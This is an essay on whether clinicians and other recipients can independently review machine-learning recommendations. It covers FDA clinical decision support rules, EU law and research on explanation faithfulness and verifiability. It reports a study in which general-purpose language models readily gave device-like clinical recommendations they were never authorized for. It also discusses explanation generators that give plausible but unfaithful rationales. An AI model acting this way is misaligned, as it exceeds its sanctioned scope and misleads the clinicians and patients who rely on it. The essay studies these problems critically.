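# When can a machine learning recommendation be independently reviewed by the person who receives it?

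## What does it mean to review the basis of a recommendation?

A machine learning model is a computer program that uses patterns in past cases to produce its output. Many such models now give professionals recommendations, such as to approve a loan, order a scan or send a patient home. The recipient has to decide whether to act on the recommendation and is usually responsible for the result, so regulators tend to expect recipients to judge recommendations and not just follow them. In the United States, this expectation has legal force for clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), cites a statute whose application depends on whether the professional can "independently review the basis" of what the software recommends.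 The basis consists of the inputs, the method and the evidence for it, and the reasons for the recommendation in the particular case. It is much less clear what reviewing all of this would require, especially when the model relies on patterns that nobody picked out.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor on a hospital ward is looking after a 67-year-old woman who came in the previous evening with pneumonia. His screen shows the software's output: "Risk of deterioration 11%, low risk, suitable for discharge home." The ward is short of beds, and he has to decide by noon whether to discharge her.

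The invented software resembles a real model. *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* (Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that flags pneumonia inpatients who are unlikely to need advanced breathing support or to die in hospital. The model only estimates risk, whereas the invented software also recommends discharge. The real model is also intended for selecting patients for clinical trials, as well as for use at the bedside.

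### How the model came by its rule

The inputs are the facts about the patient that go into the model. In the real model, they are age, sex, race, a few chronic illnesses, and the vital signs and blood results from the first six hours in hospital. The output is a probability between 0 and 1, which is labelled high risk if it is above a cut-off of 0.30.

Developers train a model on the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. *Early machine learning prediction of hospitalized patients at low risk* (Odeyemi, Lal and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that Gyimah and colleagues later tested. Its developers used the records of 4,379 adults treated at a single centre between 2009 and 2019. That model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Suppose that the model on the ward is a neural network instead. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies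 the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. The training program runs a past patient's inputs through the network, compares the output with what happened to that patient, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. For a patient who did deteriorate, an output of 0.11 gives an error of about 2.2, while an output of 0.80 gives an error of only 0.2. The program repeats the adjustment many times over all the records, until the total error stops falling.

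No one writes a rule about pneumonia at any point in this process. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, contrast two ways of building an intelligent system. In the older one, people design the symbols and the rules for reasoning with them. In the other, people design only the procedure that changes the connection strengths, and the network learns its internal representations from the data, with each layer combining the features of the layer below into more abstract ones. A unit in the ward's network may respond strongly to patients over 60 with slightly low sodium and no lactate result. (Lactate is a blood test that doctors often order when they fear that the tissues are short of oxygen.) This combination is a learned feature, which is a pattern that no person specified but that proved useful in training. A network can contain hundreds of them.

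A missing test can help a model predict how a patient will do. Doctors order lactate for the patients who worry them, so in the old records the patients without a result would mostly have done well. Gyimah and colleagues deliberately treat a missing value as possibly informative because such gaps are common in practice.

The 2025 pneumonia guideline from NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England, uses a score called CURB65. A patient gets one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol per litre, a respiratory rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. A total of 0 or 1 means low risk. A doctor can work out the score by hand and dispute any of its criteria. The network's rule can also be written out in full, as a list of weights, but reading them would not help the doctor understand it.

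### Four things the doctor might review

The doctor might review the inputs. The network used a respiratory rate of 18 breaths a minute, which matches the chart. A nurse counted it when the patient arrived, but the doctor now counts 26 at the bedside. An input can therefore match the record and still be out of date. This is a real possibility with a design like that of Gyimah and colleagues, who use the earliest value in the six-hour window.

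The doctor might review the method by asking who the test patients were, whether they resemble his own, and how often patients below the cut-off deteriorated anyway. All of this concerns averages. Odeyemi and colleagues set their cut-off so that at least 85 of every 100 patients labelled low risk would not deteriorate. A model can meet that target and still be wrong about 15 of the 100, and the target doesn't help the doctor tell whether the woman in front of him is one of them.

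A reviewer can also ask for the reasons this patient got 11% rather than 4% or 40%. This question is about the computation, so a complete answer would list what moved the number up or down inside the network. That answer could be correct even if the number were badly wrong.

He might also review the answer itself, that she is at low risk, by judging whether the evidence available to him this morning supports sending her home. Judging a single recommendation in this way is case-level review. Her outcome cannot refute the 11% figure, since she could deteriorate or not at that level of risk, and he will learn the outcome only after he has decided. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes much the same distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use.

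A reviewer can easily do one of these well and fail at another. Suppose the woman does not know what day it is, and her daughter says this is new. The network has no input for confusion. A doctor who checked every input against the chart, read the validation study and found no problem with either would still be about to discharge a patient who should probably stay. A colleague who knew nothing about the software but talked to her for two minutes would judge the recommendation better.

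A model can also give right answers for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues recount a case from earlier work in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training data and the held-out test data. A model that relies on this correlation can have correct inputs, excellent test scores and mostly right answers on the old records, but the correlation will no longer hold once the hospital numbers its patients differently. To notice the problem, someone would have to examine what the model based its predictions on.

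Tools that explain models mostly help answer the question about reasons. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) sorts the questions users might ask of an AI product into nine kinds, including what data the system learned from, how well it performs, why it gave this output, and what would have to change for it to give another. The paper bases the list on what existing techniques could answer. The list doesn't include whether the output is right this time, which is the question the doctor most needs to settle.

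### Three explanations of the same output

A feature attribution scores each input by how much it changed the output. The doctor would see a bar chart showing that age 67 raised the predicted risk, while the respiratory rate of 18, the normal urea and the lack of a lactate result lowered it.

Exemplar retrieval shows past cases that the model treats as similar to the current one. The doctor would see, say, five earlier pneumonia patients with their ages, blood results and outcomes, four of whom went home on the second day and stayed well. The model treats cases as similar when its internal numbers for them are close, but a doctor may not consider those cases similar.

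A rationale is a written justification. For example, the screen might show "Stable observations, normal urea and no serious chronic illness; early discharge is reasonable."

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithfulness and plausibility, which people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful or whether the model was correct. A model can therefore give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, which is hard to see from the ward and may be worse for the patient than no explanation.

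The rationale above could easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose that a second program wrote it, trained on thousands of doctors' discharge letters. This program receives the patient's record and the label "low risk", has no access to the network, and produces the sentence a doctor would typically write in that situation. Meanwhile, the 11% depended heavily on the missing lactate result, which is absent from the sentence. Had the label been "high risk", the same program would have written an equally sensible sentence about her age and her infection. Jacovi and Goldberg give this kind of add-on text generator as an example of a system trained for plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness.

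The doctor can't detect the problem by reading more carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and leaves something out. They would rather measure faithfulness by degrees.

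Faithfulness matters, but it is not enough for the doctor, because it concerns only whether the explanation matches the model, not whether either is right about the patient. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes the general argument for scientific uses of machine learning. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world. The paper argues that even perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness would not show that the world works the way the model does. For example, a faithful attribution may show that the missing lactate result lowered the estimate, but this does not mean that leaving out blood tests protects the lungs.

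An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting conveys nothing true about how the system works. Whether an explanation matches the model and whether it helps someone notice a wrong output therefore need separate evidence.

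### What "independently" adds

Hospitals used the word "independent" for double-checking medicines long before machine learning. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, define a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. In their example of an independent check, a second person counts pills without knowing the first person's number, writes down the result, and only then compares the two, because people who know what they are supposed to find tend to find it. They distinguish this from a review that draws on professional knowledge, as when a nurse reads a prescription and realises that the drug needs a different carrier solution. That kind of review depends on the nurse knowing something the prescription does not contain, and it matters little whether she has already seen the answer.

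The doctor has already seen the 11%, so he can no longer make a blind count, though a ward could have doctors record their own estimates first. He can still meet the weaker condition of having some ground for judgment that does not come from the model. An explanation does not necessarily give him one. If he feels reassured because the bar chart fits the output, he is relying on agreement between two things that both come from the model.

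The NICE guideline is a second source. Based on the chart alone, the woman scores one point on CURB65, for her age. For a score of 0 or 1, the guideline suggests considering discharge home, which agrees with the software. Her confusion raises the score to two, and the options expand to include a virtual ward, same-day emergency care, hospital care at home or a bed on the ward. The guideline also advises against routine discharge when a patient has had two or more warning signs in the past 24 hours. She has two of the listed signs, abnormal mental status and a respiratory rate of 24 or above.

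The first of those scores is somewhat suspect, however, because the guideline and the network agreed partly as a result of relying on the same chart, which had an outdated respiratory rate and didn't mention confusion. Sources that share inputs can also share errors. The doctor disagreed with the software only when he went to the bedside.

An explanation can still be useful if it directs the clinician to something he can check. The attribution gives weight to a respiratory rate of 18, so he counts the patient's breaths again. It also gives weight to the missing lactate result, but he happens to know that a colleague ordered the test and the laboratory lost the sample. In the old records, a missing result meant that nobody was worried. That is not true of this patient, so he can discount that part of the estimate. This comes close to verification, which means establishing whether an answer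 is right without having to trust its source. It works because he knows things about respiratory rates and lost samples that he did not learn from the model.

If the lactate bar instead showed a learned feature that combines a dozen blood values in a way no textbook describes, the doctor would have no knowledge of his own to check it against, even if the attribution were entirely faithful. He could only take that part of the recommendation on trust, or set it aside and judge the patient some other way.

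## What does the law expect the recipient to be able to review?

Under US law, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA can require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before any doctor uses it. In the 21st Century Cures Act (2016), Congress made an exception for some decision support software that professionals can review for themselves. For that software, the doctor's review takes the place of the regulator's. If the software has qualified for the exception but the doctor on the ward can't really review the 11%, perhaps nobody outside the company has examined the software.

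*The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) traces the exception to lobbying by the software industry. In 2013 the FDA and its foreign counterparts agreed on a definition of stand-alone software as a medical device. Companies feared broad regulation and pressed Congress to clarify the law.

### The four criteria

Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

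1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
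4. Its purpose is to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on any of them when making a decision about an individual patient.

Software that fails a criterion remains a device, which the FDA may regulate closely or leave alone, but the failure does not make it illegal. As the FDA noted in its 2022 guidance, the health secretary can also issue a formal order to bring excluded software back under regulation if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

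Many of the models with the least familiar features fail the first criterion because they analyse medical images, signals or patterns, so the law does not go on to consider whether a doctor could review them. The FDA counts X-rays, scans and pathology slides as images, and the heart's electrical activity picked up by ECG leads as a signal. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements, such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor, and the FDA also includes genetic sequences in this group. One FDA example is a program that classifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign using its fractal dimension, a measure of how irregular its shape is. A doctor would struggle to judge fractal dimension by eye, but the program is a device regardless, because it analyses an image.

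Whether a program is a device can depend on the form in which it receives a finding. A program that reads a mammogram is a device, but one that reads the radiologist's written report of that mammogram may not be. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while a continuous stream of glucose readings is a pattern. The ward's network uses single blood results and early vital signs, and the FDA said in 2026 that routine vital signs taken at separate encounters generally do not form a pattern by themselves. The network therefore probably meets the first criterion, and its learned features become a problem under the fourth.

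Congress did not define "basis" or say how much reliance counts as "primarily". But the wording does make clear that the decision concerns an individual patient and that the professional is not supposed to rely primarily on any of the recommendations, so a good average record would not seem to be enough. The professional may still give a recommendation some weight. The FDA reads the two halves of the criterion together to mean that professionals should get enough information about the basis to decide on their own judgment. Evans and Ossorio give a more concrete reading, in which the maker must intend the software to explain its rationale in terms that a clinician could understand, question and possibly reject.

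The criterion exists so that the doctor can reject a recommendation. Evans and Ossorio infer that Congress regarded a doctor's ability to override the software as an extra layer of safety, and they suspect that most patients would agree. They also point out that an override can do harm, because a doctor may ignore well-established knowledge that the software has correctly applied, or trust established knowledge that outcome data have shown to be wrong. But he may also know something that the software was never built to consider, as the doctor on the ward does once he has found that his patient is confused.

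### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA first proposed a strict interpretation in December 2017. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), a law firm's comparison of the agency's first two drafts, quotes the condition that the professional must "be able to reach the same recommendation on his or her own". The recommendation also had to rest on publicly available information. CURB65, the pneumonia score that a doctor can add up by hand, would easily satisfy both conditions, but the ward's network would not in any useful sense. The doctor might agree that the patient is at low risk, but he would have reached that conclusion differently, so his agreement would tell him little about how the network reached it.

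The 2017 draft did not discuss machine learning, which Evans and Ossorio call disappointing. The draft confirmed that the exception covers software that applies drug labels, guidelines and accepted practice. Evans and Ossorio compare such software to an electronic library, which the FDA could hardly have regulated anyway, because the First Amendment limits federal agencies' power over libraries. The agency offered no test for the harder case of software that infers new medical knowledge from past patients' records.

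In its second draft, of September 2019, the FDA dropped both of the strict conditions and accepted that machine learning software could qualify. The maker had to explain the algorithm's "logic and inputs" and make them available so that the professional could evaluate the basis for a recommendation. Software with an unexplained algorithm would be a device, but whether the FDA planned to regulate it depended on how serious the patient's condition was. A law firm's article on JD Supra describes one that the FDA did plan to regulate, an unexplained algorithm that identifies hospital patients with type 1 diabetes who are at increased risk of heart problems after surgery. *A Very Fine Line*, a summary by the law firm AGG, describes one that the FDA did not plan to regulate, an unexplained algorithm that checks blood tests and weight for warning signs of a less serious condition.

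The word "logic" is hard to apply to a neural network. It could mean the training procedure, which is the same for every patient, or the full list of weights, which no doctor could use. It could also mean whatever produced 11% for this woman, and only this would help much in reviewing an individual case. The National Center for Health Research (NCHR) raised a related objection in its comments on the FDA's draft, which would have accepted a plain-language description of the software's purpose, intended user, inputs and basis for its recommendation. NCHR thought this was too little for AI and wanted a detailed description of the main components used to build the model, including the sources of data.

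The final guidance of September 2022 had a longer list of disclosures, but it also tightened the FDA's reading of the third criterion. The FDA decided that a risk probability or score for a specific disease was a specific output, not the kind of recommendation Congress had in mind. It was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, which it thought more likely when software presents one answer instead of several options. Under that reading, the ward software would have been a device however well it explained the 11%. Critics of the 2022 text, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

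The FDA issued the current version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The agency still holds that software giving a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. This leniency does not apply if the software also uses genetic variants with no established relevance, or if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The woman with pneumonia could also be admitted to a ward, so software that recommends only discharge might not qualify.

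A smaller change of wording affects machine learning more directly. In 2022 the FDA recommended that makers summarise the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. In 2026 it recommended that they summarise the "general approach" instead, in as much detail as suits the user, and said the summary "could include" the logic or methods. The FDA now also asks makers to avoid information overload, which is a reasonable concern when the users are doctors. But a maker could read the new wording as permission to describe a neural network in a sentence or two.

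The FDA names machine learning in both final versions as one possible approach and discusses a trained algorithm among its 2026 examples, so Covington slightly overstates the case when it describes both versions as silent on AI. But the agency never explains how a model that learned its own features could pass.

### What the maker should disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA now recommends that makers provide:

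- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that professionals can judge whether the data represent their own patients and where performance is untested or uneven;
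- relevant information about the particular patient, along with what is known and unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

These are recommendations, and a developer may use another approach that achieves the same goal. The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their approach works.

The list would have helped the doctor on the ward. A statement of the inputs would have shown him that confusion was not among them, and a warning about missing values would have alerted him to the lost lactate result. Neither disclosure requires understanding how the network works internally.

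The third item on the list mostly concerns the system's average performance. Whether such evidence could replace case-level review is a separate question. The fourth item is more about the reasons for a particular output. The FDA believes professionals will be helped by seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria or comparing them with a reference database.

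The FDA also thinks that a recommendation should rest on information whose meaning the professional could be expected to understand independently. Its examples are identified inputs, inputs that leave out nothing material, and datasets or studies whose quality the maker has described. Learned features cause the most trouble for this condition. A doctor is familiar with age, sodium and lactate, but not with the combination of them that drives a unit in the network. A maker could argue that familiar inputs are enough, whatever the network does with them. A stricter reader could reply that the recommendation rests on the combination, which the doctor doesn't understand. On the stricter reading, very few neural networks would qualify.

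A doctor can understand an algorithm's input and still be unable to review its recommendation. Evans and Ossorio imagine an algorithm that notices that cancer patients with green cars tend to survive longer than those with red cars, and uses this to make accurate prognoses. A doctor knows what a green car is, but couldn't say why it should matter to a tumour or whether it matters for a particular patient. The FDA would probably object to the use of car colour, because it wants well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of patient information. That rule would exclude car colour even if the correlation were real and useful. It suits software that applies existing medical knowledge much better than software whose selling point is a new discovery.

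### Why urgent decisions fail

The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exception, however much the maker discloses. In 2022 it treated urgency as a reason to fail both the third and fourth criteria. In 2026 it removed urgency from its general interpretation of the third and kept it under the fourth, although several of its examples still cite both. The argument is simple. A professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis, and automation bias grows when there is no time to consider other information. The FDA distinguishes between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. (Experiments on how often clinicians make such errors are a separate body of evidence.)

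An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. So is a program that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily measurements, although a doctor might have hours to think about that prediction. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The ward doctor has until noon, which is long enough to count breaths and read a guideline if he has few other patients. But an estimate of who will deteriorate in hospital looks rather like the FDA's examples of urgent uses, so its maker would have trouble predicting whether the FDA would consider the decision time-critical.

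Under the FDA's rule, whether a recipient can review the basis for a recommendation depends partly on how much time they have, and this seems right. A clinician can use a bar chart or guideline extract to check a recommendation in a quiet clinic, but the same material can be useless during a cardiac arrest. So no one can certify an explanation as sufficient without knowing how much time the recipient will have to review it.

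### A program that passes and one that fails

One of the FDA's examples of software that meets the fourth criterion lists treatment options for patients with end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys have almost stopped working. It bases the options on practice guidelines and on the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's record. The maker identifies the intended users and patients, the guidelines, and the inputs and their quality requirements. It also describes in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The users have enough time and training to understand the guidelines. For each patient, the output shows how the details match the guidelines' criteria for the treatment options and whether any expected information was missing.

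A kidney specialist who doubted one of the options could open the guideline, find the criterion and compare it with the patient's results to see whether the program had misapplied it. She would not need to know how the program works, because its recommendation is based on a separate document.

The failing example lists follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. The program uses her medical record, including the findings in the latest mammogram report, and does not analyse the image itself. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The maker states its purpose, users, patients and outputs, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still considers it a device, for three reasons:

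- The maker has not adequately disclosed the inputs, so the professional can't tell what the program is considering from the record or the radiologist's report.
- The professional has no details about the independence of the development and validation data, such as how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, and so cannot assess whether the results generalize.
- Nothing tells the professional which key variables influenced the recommendations.

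The agency reaches its verdict on the three defects taken together, and does not say whether one alone would have been enough.

Suppose the maker fixed all three by publishing the list of inputs, a breakdown of the data, and a chart of the variables that counted most for each patient. On paper, the program would then look much like the FDA's passing examples, but a doctor using it would still be less able to review its recommendations than the kidney specialist. The chart might show that breast density pushed an extra ultrasound up the list, but it would not show that the ultrasound was a good idea, and there would be no guideline criterion to compare it with. The FDA does not require an account of the key variables to be faithful to the model. Nor does it require that doctors who use the account catch more wrong recommendations than doctors who don't.

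Some of the examples that pass rely on databases rather than guidelines. One program ranks approved cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and gives the doctor the full reports along with the studies that best match the patient. Another suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. It compares each patient with people in its database who are similar in age, disease severity and demographics. This comparison is close to exemplar retrieval, with the advantage that the doctor knows what "similar" means.

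### The maker's intent

Evans and Ossorio's main objection is that software can qualify under the statute without succeeding in explaining itself to doctors, as long as its maker intends it to do so. When the FDA assesses a product's intended use, the maker's statements in labels and advertising tend to settle the matter, and the agency has had little success using evidence of known misuse to counter those statements. A company could therefore write that doctors must independently verify every recommendation, sell software whose recommendations no doctor can verify, and avoid regulation.

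Doctors would bear much of the risk. If the label calls for independent review, a doctor who relies primarily on the software is using it off-label, meaning for something other than its stated purpose. This is legal, and the FDA has limited power to interfere. But according to Evans and Ossorio, liability for injuries from off-label use generally falls on the doctor rather than the manufacturer.

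They answer the objection with an analogy. If a manufacturer declares that its pig is intended to fly, the FDA does not have to believe it, because an impossible use cannot credibly be the intended one. Similarly, the agency could reject a claim that software enables independent review by showing that the intended users are unlikely to understand the basis of its recommendations. This saves the criterion, but only if the FDA can tell which software is too opaque for its users to understand.

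Evans and Ossorio suggest two ways the FDA could judge whether software is understandable. It could ask experts in explainable AI and human psychology to list the features that make software understandable. The experts would have to decide, for instance, whether an explanation may use 50 variables or only five, and whether a statistical association is enough without a plausible cause. Alternatively, the FDA could require the software's maker to gather evidence from doctors by showing a panel some of the software's output and asking, "Does this make any sense to you?"

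The panel is the better idea, since the number of variables is a poor guide to whether a busy doctor can use an explanation. But it is the wrong question to ask the panel whether an explanation makes sense, because that measures plausibility, and a fluent rationale for a wrong answer might well make sense to everyone. A more relevant test would mix correct and incorrect recommendations, give doctors the explanation and the time they would have at work, and count how many of each kind they rejected. Both counts are needed because a panel that rejected everything would catch every error. The FDA's remark about usability testing allows for such a test, but nothing requires a maker to run one.

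The opposite risk is that if the FDA treated all but the simplest software as unexplainable, makers of more sophisticated systems would have little reason to spend money on explaining them. Evans and Ossorio also wonder how an algorithm that can't be explained to a physician could be explained to the FDA. Part of the answer is that the FDA can demand tests against cases with known answers, as it has done for software that screens mammograms. An individual doctor couldn't do that for the patient in front of her.

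### Language models and the debate since January 2026

General-purpose language models make the emphasis on intent harder to defend. Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, tested whether two popular models would give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a device function. Both readily did so in a range of clinical scenarios, although the FDA had not authorized any language model for that purpose. The same chatbot can summarise a guideline for one doctor, which looks like excluded software, and tell another what to do in an emergency. Its maker may intend neither use. A test based on a product's intended purpose does not fit well when the user's question determines what the product does.

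The January 2026 guidance was still the FDA's latest on clinical decision support that autumn, and no bill to amend the exception appears to be before Congress. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released in August 2026, opens a wider discussion but proposes no change of policy. Lenz (2026) describes its main ideas in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA would rank generative AI devices by how independently they act, from giving information to full autonomy, and by how much harm would follow from relying on a wrong output. It would evaluate them somewhat like doctors, testing their competence before use and re-evaluating them periodically afterwards. Evaluation could include benchmarks, trials on real patient inputs and review by clinicians.

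This approach puts more weight on testing the system and less on the recipient's ability to understand how it works. Some recipients would welcome that. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups were discussing regulated devices, not excluded software, but their argument fits poorly with the Cures Act, which depends on doctors being able to do much of the evaluation. The FDA plans to finalize its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

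### Explanation and oversight in the European Union

In European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets the person a decision concerns, rather than the person who receives the recommendation, ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. When Evans and Ossorio compared the GDPR with the Cures Act in 2018, scholars still disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a "right to explanation". The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the assessment had been made.

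The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she would not be able to understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

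The customer knows the facts about herself, while a doctor or loan officer reviewing a recommendation about someone else often doesn't know that person's facts. If she learns that a higher income would have changed the result, she can check the income on file and contest the decision if it is wrong. She can't easily check whether income deserves so much weight. This judgment gives the phone company no right to an explanation, even though it received the credit assessment and acted on it.

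Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people using them can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include credit scoring and many medical devices. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the FDA treats as a reason to keep software under regulation. In 2026, the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

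Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require that the overseer be able to review the basis of each recommendation, so in that respect it is less strict than the Cures Act. But a provider who satisfies Article 14 must still meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and documentation, whereas an American maker who meets all four Cures Act criteria has no device requirements to meet.

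## What must an explanation supply for the recipient to catch an error?

Neither the American nor the European rules specify what an explanation must contain to help someone catch a wrong recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Here, "helps" means leading to complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either would alone. The claim covers only people deciding individual cases, so an explanation that fails them may still help an engineer find a fault in the model.

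### Mazes and certificates

In Fok and Weld's main example, a person has to decide whether a model is right that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If the model gives her only the answer "yes", she can either trust it or solve the maze herself, in which case the model is pointless. If the model also draws the route, she can trace the line and check whether it crosses a wall, without needing to know how the model found it.

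The drawn route resembles what computer scientists call a certificate. Suppose someone wants to colour a map of 50 regions with three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are 3^50 possible colourings, or about 700,000 billion billion, and finding one that works may take a very long search. But anyone can check a finished colouring, which is the certificate, by looking at each pair of neighbours, and a flat map of 50 regions has at most 144 such pairs. Three-colouring is one of the NP-complete problems. A computer can check a proposed solution to any of them quickly, but finding a solution probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Mazes are much easier for a computer to solve, and resemble NP-complete problems only in that a person needs far less effort to check a route than to find one.

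Checking an explanation is better at confirming an answer than at refuting it. An open route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, but if the proposed route crosses a wall, another may still reach the exit. Similarly, a recipient who finds a fault in an explanation loses a reason to believe the answer but does not necessarily learn that it is wrong.

What an explanation must supply also depends on the question. If the person has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them hardly helps. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would be enough. This seems to fall slightly short, because the person could compare the three lengths but would still have to trust that the model had found the shortest route to each exit.

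An explanation's format does not show whether it will help the recipient catch an error. Fok and Weld compare two models that both highlight text. One outputs that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that states this, so the recipient can confirm the answer. The other labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The praise is a believable reason for the wrong answer, and the recipient can find the error only by reading the rest of the review. A model can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a recipient who therefore rejects the answer introduces an error.

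Many professional decisions depend on events that nobody can check yet. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which a model makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on those details could have helped the loan officer tell which borrower would default. The doctor on the ward has the same difficulty with the 11% figure.

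### Testing the thesis

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from 25 papers, and none of the results contradicts their thesis. In 21 of them, the explanation did not enable verification and there was no complementary performance, meaning that the person and model together did not outperform both the person alone and the model alone. In three more, the explanation did not enable verification and the team did outperform both, but so did teams that saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The remaining five had both verification and complementary performance. They involved trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia text, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

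This perfect fit is weaker evidence because Fok and Weld already knew the studies' outcomes when they judged which explanations enabled verification. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so they had to choose a cutoff for "yes". For example, two of the studies used rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts. The table lists "no" for the one that failed and "yes" for the one that succeeded, which let people interact with the model. The interaction may well have made the answers easier to check, but someone who hadn't seen the results might have given both studies the same label.

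All five successes also involved questions or puzzles with a definite answer, while many of the failures involved predicting things like prices, incomes or reoffending. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task. The table would be stronger evidence if people who did not know the results had done the classifying.

In a later experiment at Google DeepMind, online workers judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Every group of workers had the same task, but each saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

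Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for workers without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was correct. When it was wrong, workers over-relied on it, accepting the wrong recommendation and scoring significantly worse than workers without help.

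The result fits the thesis in one respect, since quotations are the part of the output that a person can best check. But the workers who also saw the verdict had the same quotations and still over-relied on the output. Being able to verify an answer is evidently not enough if the rest of the display leads people to think they don't need to. The benefit also depended on the workers' skill. In a later round, when they had more practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

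### The effort of checking

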